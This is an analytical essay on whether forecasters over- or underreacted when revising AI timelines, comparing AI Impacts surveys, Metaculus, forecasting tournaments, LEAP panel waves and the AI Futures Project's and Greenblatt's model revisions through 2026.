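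The test detects underreaction in people who later catch up, but can miss it in those who never do. It can also give a false positive for a sensible forecaster whose probability usually drifts one way and occasionally jumps the other. For example, the chance of AGI by 2030 should fall a little whenever time passes without news, and jump to 100% if AGI arrives. The average product is zero only if the records include such jumps in the right proportion. No record of AGI forecasts includes an arrival yet, so a slow, steady decline is poor evidence of underreaction.

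### Which mistake to expect about AI

People watching AI may overreact or underreact, depending on how strong the evidence is. A few weeks of news is usually weak evidence, because one release or benchmark score is a poor guide to the long-run pace of progress. Based on the experiments, we should expect people to overreact to it. A year or more of consistent results can be strong evidence, and we should expect people to underreact to that.

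The prediction also depends on how stable AI progress is. In the earlier example of an index that grew at double its old pace for four quarters, the right probability of a lasting change was 51% if such changes come every ten years, 73% if every four, and 85% if every two. Someone who completely ignored how often such changes come would give the same answer in all three cases. If they said 70%, they would overreact by 19 points in the first case, be about right in the second, and underreact by 15 points in the third.

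Epoch AI's data show only one clear change of pace in four years, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart. So the size of a revision alone isn't enough to judge whether a forecaster overreacted. People who disagree about a revision may be assuming different rates at which AI progress changes pace, and it would help if they stated those rates first. The experiments are a limited guide here because Massey and Wu told participants the chance of a switch, while an AI forecaster has to estimate it.

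A forecaster can overreact to each release and still adjust too slowly to the trend. Their monthly revisions would then tend to reverse, while their yearly revisions would keep moving in the same direction. Anyone checking a forecaster's record should run the same-direction test on both monthly and yearly revisions.

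## How surveys and forecasting panels revised

Surveys and panels record what many people expected on a known date, so later results can show whether they revised their forecasts too much or too little. The main difficulty is that the people and the questions often change between rounds.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known revision in these surveys' forecasts, which concerns when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume no major disruption to science.

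| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The median forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 14 months between the last two surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The change looks smaller as a probability. The chance of arrival by 2047 rose from about 33%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates, to 50% in the next survey.

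Nearer dates barely moved: across 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 later, and the average moved only one year earlier. The expected wait for machines that outperform people at every task fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. If researchers had concluded that AI was advancing faster at everything, all the waits should have shrunk in proportion, and a task ten years away should have moved more than three years earlier.

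The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the eventful year did. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give the milestone a 50% chance, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when every occupation would be automated, the median was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. They don't know why the milestone and occupation questions, which are so similar, get such different answers. People may have become more cautious after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which only the occupation question asked them to do. The effect of wording shows that researchers don't hold these dates firmly, but it can't explain the revision, because even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast.

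The 2023 survey also sampled more widely than the 2022 one, covering six publication venues instead of two conferences and drawing about four times as many participants. Respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the wider sample probably didn't cause the shift. Still, only 15% of the people contacted took part, and the published medians don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

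Before the jump, the forecast date had barely moved from 2016 to 2022. Six years without the milestone should by themselves have pushed the date later, so researchers must have become somewhat more optimistic for it to stay nearly the same. Forecasts in the 2040s also predate the jump. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier survey of experts, though with different respondents and a different question.

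### Metaculus

Anyone on Metaculus can revise their forecast at any time. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass a long Turing test against expert judges, assemble a model car, and do well on academic and programming tests. The community's median fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about six years away, or 2031, in early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. By February 2026 the median had moved back to 2033.

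The crowd's median forecast for AGI moved two years later during 2025, which is more than the passage of time would usually explain. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI would have moved the median only one year later. Either the crowd lowered its estimate of the pace of progress, or different people were forecasting.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, though the forecasters follow the same news and read one another's work.

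### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI's arrival date yet, but many benchmark forecasts have reached their deadlines. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests. For June 2022 they expected about 13% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model scored about 68%. On a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering, progress was slower than they expected.

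A year later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about AI and other threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant field. The others were "superforecasters", most of whom had placed in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier government-funded tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

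| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, were slower. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons.

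Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores should probably start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran around the end of 2024. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column divides the actual gain during the year by the gain that the median respondent expected, starting from the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024:

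| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

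The gains averaged 115% of what people expected, though they fell well short on one benchmark and were well ahead on two. Some forecasters had expected SWE-bench scores to approach 90% because companies train specifically for it. Some had also expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores that might look dangerous.

The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate, but Epoch AI found that answers given before o3's release were about 30 points too low and later ones about 10 points too high. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the early group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's reviewer also thinks he moved too far after o3, having written in May 2025 that he expected the score to clearly exceed 50%. One impressive result moved people more than it should have, as the experiments on weak evidence would lead us to expect.

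Respondents could also give 80% ranges. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained the result, so people were about as uncertain as they should have been. For revenue, only 58% contained it. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

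### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since mid-2025. Because many of the same people answer each time, researchers can see whether individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

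As in the first wave, participants rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Because so many people made large changes in opposite directions, much of the individual movement was probably noise, which makes the small net rise easier to trust than any one person's revision.

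The panel also forecast when AGI will arrive. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and 2047.

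The 2050 figure is a conditional median. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. The forecast is also for when panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

*Introducing LEAP* initially misstated what one of LEAP's own questions asked. It said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario. The institute later corrected the description.

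The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are the clearest evidence of slow updating. At the start of the survey, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months (216 days). That is the old trend, but horizons had been doubling about every four months (129 days) since 2024, and at that rate the horizon would reach 5.9 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

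The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but even the old seven-month doubling trend would reach eight hours in September 2027.

An earlier wave had a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14%. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

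### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. On this question, however, the date seems to have moved later, to a median of about 2054 according to Todd. The two figures may have been calculated slightly differently, but there is no sign that researchers moved the date earlier.

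LEAP's experts were more optimistic the following year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

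### Todd's scoring of his own forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored the forecasts he had made since March 2025, most of them as a member of LEAP:

| Question | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
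| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April, which he considers on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, possibly on track |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July for OpenAI and Anthropic, so possibly too high |
| AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 | OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution in September 2026 |

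Excluding the Millennium problem, he counts three outcomes within his forecast ranges and two outside them, where progress was much faster than he predicted. He had still predicted faster progress than most of the panel, and he correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Of the looser predictions in his March 2025 article, he judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

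His main explanation is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older trend. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. He also underestimated the chance of further acceleration. A median between two trends is reasonable for someone who can't tell which will hold, if their range covers both.

This can't be the main reason for the FrontierMath miss. If the new trend was twice as fast as the old one, a forecast halfway between them should have been about a third too slow. But on the S-shaped curve relating scores to ability, reaching 94% from o3's score took six to ten times as much improvement as reaching 32%, depending on whether we start from OpenAI's measurement of o3 or Epoch AI's lower one.

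Todd's other explanation fits better. He had been thinking in percentage points, but a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who makes this mistake will underestimate the middle of the curve even if they know the trend exactly. Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025. He forecast six hours for METR's horizon when the panel expected about three, which suggests that he had.

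Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

### How strong is the evidence of underreaction?

A forecast that was too slow is an underreaction only if people neglected evidence they already had, since the year may have brought a real surprise. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts come close to meeting that standard, because the faster trend was two years old and widely published. The researchers who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2054 had less evidence, although o1 and the first reasoning models were already out.

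The number of misses is weaker evidence than their size, because models that improve at mathematics usually improve at other tests too, so one burst of progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. If we treat each round as a single observation, forecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contest, the persuasion tournament and LEAP, and were about right in the survey for 2025. Even if forecasts were equally likely to be too fast or too slow, at least three underestimates in four rounds would happen 31% of the time.

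Multiplying the probabilities in the persuasion tournament's table, which assumes the four results were independent, shows that together they were 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If a single cause, such as faster progress in language models generally, explains all four, the likelihood ratio is closer to 3, the average for one question.

Selection also exaggerates the pattern of forecasts being too slow. By October 2026, an end-of-year forecast could already have proved too slow if the score had passed it, but it could not prove too fast until the year ended. Todd's revenue forecast, for example, may turn out to be too high, so scoring the same list in January could make the record look more balanced. Organisers also tend to choose benchmarks on which models score badly but might soon improve, and companies then work on them.

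Forecasters have overestimated some other trends. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the persuasion tournament, both groups expected far too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

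Some AI forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in its scenario, and the group later raised the figure to about 75%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of researchers and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. At the time of the review, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

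Since 2021, forecasters have tended to underestimate scores on tests of mathematics and programming, and many were slow to adopt the faster trend after 2024. This doesn't show that people underestimate AI's effects in general, and the reaction to o3 shows that they can also revise their forecasts too far.

### From missed benchmarks to arrival dates

Accuracy on benchmark forecasts has so far provided little evidence about whose AGI forecasts are right. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks.

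Tournament participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally would have said 5%. If the benchmark results then made the experts' view three times as credible, the figure should rise to 7%. Even if they made it 65 times as credible, the figure would rise only to 8.9%, because neither group thought early AGI was likely. To go above 9%, a forecaster needs a third view, on which both the benchmark results and early AGI were more likely than the experts thought.

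A surprising result can also show that a milestone was easier than it looked. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem three years after it could outperform people at every task. AI then produced a computer-checked solution to one such problem while AI systems managing shops were still losing money. A researcher who had thought the two milestones about equally hard could conclude that AI will soon outperform people at every task, or that famous mathematics problems need less general ability than the researcher had assumed. The more they favour the second explanation, the less they should move their AGI date.

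Suppose AGI requires an 80% time horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, which is 10.4 doublings from 1.5 hours. At the LEAP panel's implied pace of one doubling every 216 days, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours around mid-2032, but the experts' conditional median for AGI is 2050. On this rough estimate, most of their wait must come from things they don't expect the time horizon to capture, such as messy work, cost or the time it takes panellists to agree.

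If the experts adopted the faster doubling time of 129 days but kept the other 18 years unchanged, their date would move only two and a half years earlier. If they thought the same mistake affected those 18 years too, and shortened the whole wait in proportion, their date would move to about 2040.

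## How individual forecasters revised in 2025 and 2026

Surveys show how far a group moved its dates but rarely why. A few forecasters publish their reasons for each revision, so we can check whether it came from new data, a change to their model, or a change in what the forecast covers.

The AI Futures Project has given the most detailed reasons for its revisions. The table lists the main revisions by Kokotajlo and Lifland. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

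| Date | Milestone | Forecaster | Old median | New median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | AGI | Lifland | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| By December 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster trend, lower requirement |
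| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster trend |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | New methods |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | About the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The group changed its headline milestone, which can hide a revision. In August Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in late 2027, and in November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. The dates are similar, but SAR is a harder milestone, and its expected date had moved earlier by about a year.

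### Longer timelines in 2025

Lifland's AGI median moved four years later between April and November 2025. In April, two versions of the group's model put a "superhuman coder" in 2027 and 2028. This was roughly an AI that could do the work of a coding staff 30 times the size of a company's own, with every coder as good as the company's best and 30 times as fast. Lifland didn't fully trust either version, so he forecast 2030 for the coder and 2031 for AGI. In July he moved AGI to 2033 after correcting the model and seeing evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. By November he had moved it to 2035, based on early results from the model's replacement.

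The physicist titotal criticised the original model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, and thought most of the objections still applied after Lifland corrected it in June. The main complaint was that the model lacked a strong conceptual basis and had not been checked against existing data. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the group never asked people to trust the model completely and also used other evidence. Lifland's later date for the coder supports this, but his AGI date still moved each time the model changed.

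AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the replacement. With Lifland's median estimates, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The group traced the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
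| Including the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of the last change listed, about an eighth, came from new data, which showed that time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from fixing or rethinking the model. For example, in the old version, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The new version accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

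A forecaster who discovers an error like this should correct it immediately, even in a year without news. But an error that moved the forecast by years suggests that the replacement model could also be wrong by years. The largest correction reduced the estimated speed-up from AI before full automation, and the new model later proved wrong about that speed-up. By November 2026 the estimated speed-up was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The old model may have been closer on the speed-up partly because its errors happened to shift its estimate in the right direction.

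Kokotajlo's intuition differed from the new model's forecast. He felt that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away and that the events of *AI 2027* would happen perhaps a year or two late. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's dates, but widened his range in both directions.

He also wrote that he had private information favouring shorter timelines and expected to move his forecast to a somewhat earlier date within one to three months. To follow the conservation rule, he also had to assign a small probability to a large move towards a later date, enough to balance the change he expected.

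### What moved the dates in April 2026

Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder date about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. The group switched to METR's version 1.1 tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

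We can estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered by starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and counting 2,000 hours as a working year:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Doublings left | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 68 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 49 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 10.7 | 43 |

The shorter doubling time saves about 18 months, and the lower requirement saves another six. If we lower the requirement first, while doublings still take 5.5 months, that saves nearly nine. Either way, the lower requirement accounts for between a quarter and a third of the change. The group's real model moved less than this calculation because later doublings in that model take less time.

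The group shortened its estimate of the doubling time for three reasons. The latest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, METR's new tasks gave a faster trend for much the same period, and the group had looked more closely at the existing data. Only the first reason was news about recent AI progress, so much of the April revision came from a better estimate of progress that had already happened.

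The lower requirement is harder to assess. Kokotajlo kept his definition of the Automated Coder but lowered his estimate of the time horizon it would need, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the model was more useful than he had expected from an AI with its time horizon, that was new evidence about the horizon required. But if it impressed him only because its horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice, since the trend already included that horizon.

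The AI Futures Project also mentioned softer evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year in early February, nine months after its release. Some respected researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research soon. The group gave this only a little weight, but its reasoning follows the conservation rule. If nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so some expecting one must be evidence for it.

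The final support was an estimate that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project calculated that at this pace, the rapid takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the 65% figure averaged very different results. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the group's own estimate, the speed-up from AI assistance was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average considerably. The group noted in a reply on the blog that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

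Within months, the estimated speed-up also went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Some of that change was probably real, but METR's early estimate was probably also too low.

### The small change in August

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their timelines had shortened slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier, which is small compared with his 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070.

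Their confidence came partly from having three ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI revenue. All three gave similar dates, but they shared the rest of the model, including how much automated coding speeds up research. The November surprise came from that shared part, and agreement between the methods couldn't reveal an error there.

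The August dates also assumed development at the fastest feasible pace. Adding this assumption can make a date earlier without any news about AI, so comparing these dates with older ones requires checking whether the older forecasts allowed for deliberate delays.

### Filtering the model in November

The November revision began with METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the pace of progress to 1.9 times its old level, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A speedup that large was very unlikely under the August model.

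The model normally produces a forecast by running many simulations, each with values drawn for the uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments. The forecast is the spread of arrival dates across the runs. In November the group left the model and its inputs unchanged but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times that month. The median SAR date in those runs was February 2027.

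This is a simple form of Bayes' rule, in which a run that matches the evidence counts fully and any other run counts for nothing. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on a small, unusual part of the model. In Kokotajlo's version, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would reach it. The group had never needed those runs to be realistic in other respects.

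Lifland and colleagues tried adding a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, although that figure was uncertain. This made the forecast later, because most of the matching runs had accelerated more sharply between May and November.

The matching runs also typically assume that by September 2026, AI was as good as the median human researcher at judging what research to do. Evidence published after the revision gives some reason to doubt this. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful. That test covered public models, though, and Anthropic's internal models may have been better.

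The group didn't rely on filtering alone. It also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Predicted SAR date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgment at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much staff say AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each index point adds to AI's speed-up of research | July or December 2027 |
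| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff | During 2027 |
| The filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

Most of these dates are in 2027, but several of the methods use data from Anthropic. If the company's figures exaggerate AI's contribution, the dates from those methods are all too early.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had hurried to publish and might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions. They warned that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and they had only preliminary explanations for why their model had been wrong. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

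### When the model has nearly ruled out what happened

If an outcome appears to have happened after a forecaster's model gave it less than a 4% chance, the forecaster has three possible explanations. The model may be sound and an unlikely outcome may have occurred, the model may be wrong, or the evidence may be misleading and the outcome may not have happened.

Suppose the forecaster was 80% sure in August that the model was sound. A sound model gives a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and they would give it 25% if the model were flawed. If the speed-up is real, there is a 60% chance that METR would report roughly what it did. The table shows how much then depends on METR's chance of reporting the same thing when the true speed-up is much smaller. All the figures are invented:

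| Explanation | If METR's false-alarm chance is 2% | If it is 5% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed-up, sound model | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| Real speed-up, flawed model | 44% | 32% | 21% |
| Much smaller speed-up | 27% | 48% | 65% |

The filtered forecast is right only under the first explanation, whose probability stays below 30% here. Under the second, AI is already greatly speeding up research, but the model is a poor guide to what happens next, so the simpler extrapolations deserve more weight. Under the third, the forecaster should stay closer to the August dates. A sensible forecast combines all three and will usually be later than February 2027.

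If a second company let outsiders examine its records and they found a similar speed-up, the third explanation, that METR was simply wrong, would become much less likely. The forecaster would still have to choose between the first two, and only more data about what happens after the speed-up could help with that. Some of that data will arrive by the end of February 2027. If there is no SAR by then, about half of the runs that survived the filter will have been wrong.

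Lifland's revision was larger than Kokotajlo's. Lifland's August distribution implies roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and an SAR should have been less likely than that because it is harder to build. In November he thought an SAR in 2027 was more likely than not, which is at least two and a half times his earlier probability. By Carlsmith's limit, he should have given such a large rise no more than a 40% chance in August. The size of the revision alone doesn't show that his August forecast was unreasonable.

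### Greenblatt's two reversals

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, kept the milestone and the deadlines fixed, so his record is easier to read. He forecasts when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development:

| Forecast made | Chance by the start of 2029 | Chance by the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% |
| April 2026 | Just under 30% | Not given |

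The August revision followed the release of GPT-5. Greenblatt accepted that AI had advanced faster in 2025 than its historical rate, but he had thought a much larger acceleration was plausible, and it hadn't happened. For full automation by 2029, he thought AI would probably need to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which he considered about 25% likely. The length of tasks AI could complete would have to double every 96 days on average, and he expected it to double about every 170 days. Getting from there to fully automated research engineering would probably take well over another year, and automating the rest of AI research would take even longer.

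A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, since OpenAI might, for example, have built it to be cheap to run while keeping stronger systems in development. Greenblatt relied mainly on the trend over the whole year, which weakens this objection. He also said the year's steady gains made him more confident that fast progress would continue. That partly offset his reasons for lowering his probability for the 2033 deadline, so he lowered it by only five points.

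The weakest part of Greenblatt's forecast was the 170-day doubling time, because AI's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year. He thought the faster pace might have been a one-time bump from o3. At his slower rate, AI would reach a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon was about one working week in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, which would mean two weeks by about March 2027.

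By April 2026 he had changed his mind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that AI had become much better at huge software projects whose results are easy and cheap to check. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on reasonably difficult projects of this kind that needed few new ideas. He described his probabilities as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they tended to change when he thought about them again.

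A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that these tasks look longer than they are because they are easy to split into small pieces. A large team could also do them, even if each member knew little about the whole. If so, AI's success at them is weaker evidence about projects that one person has to keep in mind for months. The commenter still agreed that recent progress was evidence for shorter timelines.

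Neither the drop from 25% to 15% nor the later rise to nearly 30% needed strong evidence, though together they may look erratic. The drop cuts the odds roughly in half, and the rise multiplies them by about 2.3. A year without the largest hoped-for acceleration could easily be half as likely on a fast timeline as on a slow one. The unexpected success with large projects could plausibly be a little over twice as likely on the fast timeline.

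In a post on Wiblin's list of further reading, Greenblatt said he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. He evidently didn't think it had, because the August update cites his private estimate that AI was multiplying research labour by 1.7. Cotra's calculation from METR's November report puts the multiplier at about ten. Anyone who accepts that figure would expect Greenblatt's condition to be met, although he set it for one model and METR's report also covers later ones.

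### The swing in opinion

The wider AI community moved in the same directions. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) described how OpenAI's first reasoning models led to optimism at the start of 2025. Sam Altman said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. By the end of the year the mood had reversed, and the Metaculus median date for AGI had slipped by more than two years.

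Wiblin gave several reasons for the reversal. Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, and many people hoped the skills would carry over to work such as booking a flight or organising an event, but mostly they didn't. Letting models think for longer seemed too expensive to keep increasing, though Wiblin later largely withdrew this argument. Reinforcement learning also needed enormous amounts of computing power for modest gains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised the situation by saying that models were becoming impressive at the pace optimists had predicted, but were becoming useful only at the slower pace pessimists had predicted.

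The failure of skills to carry over was a good reason to move a forecast later. One senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that such a transfer had been a plausible route to unexpectedly fast progress, and that 2025 had ruled it out. Ruling out a fast route should make the expected date later, even if measured progress stays on trend.

But Wiblin wasn't confident that the other arguments justified the pessimism. Companies had run into diminishing returns before and found something else to scale up each time. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown whenever one method reaches diminishing returns will be wrong as long as companies keep finding another to scale up.

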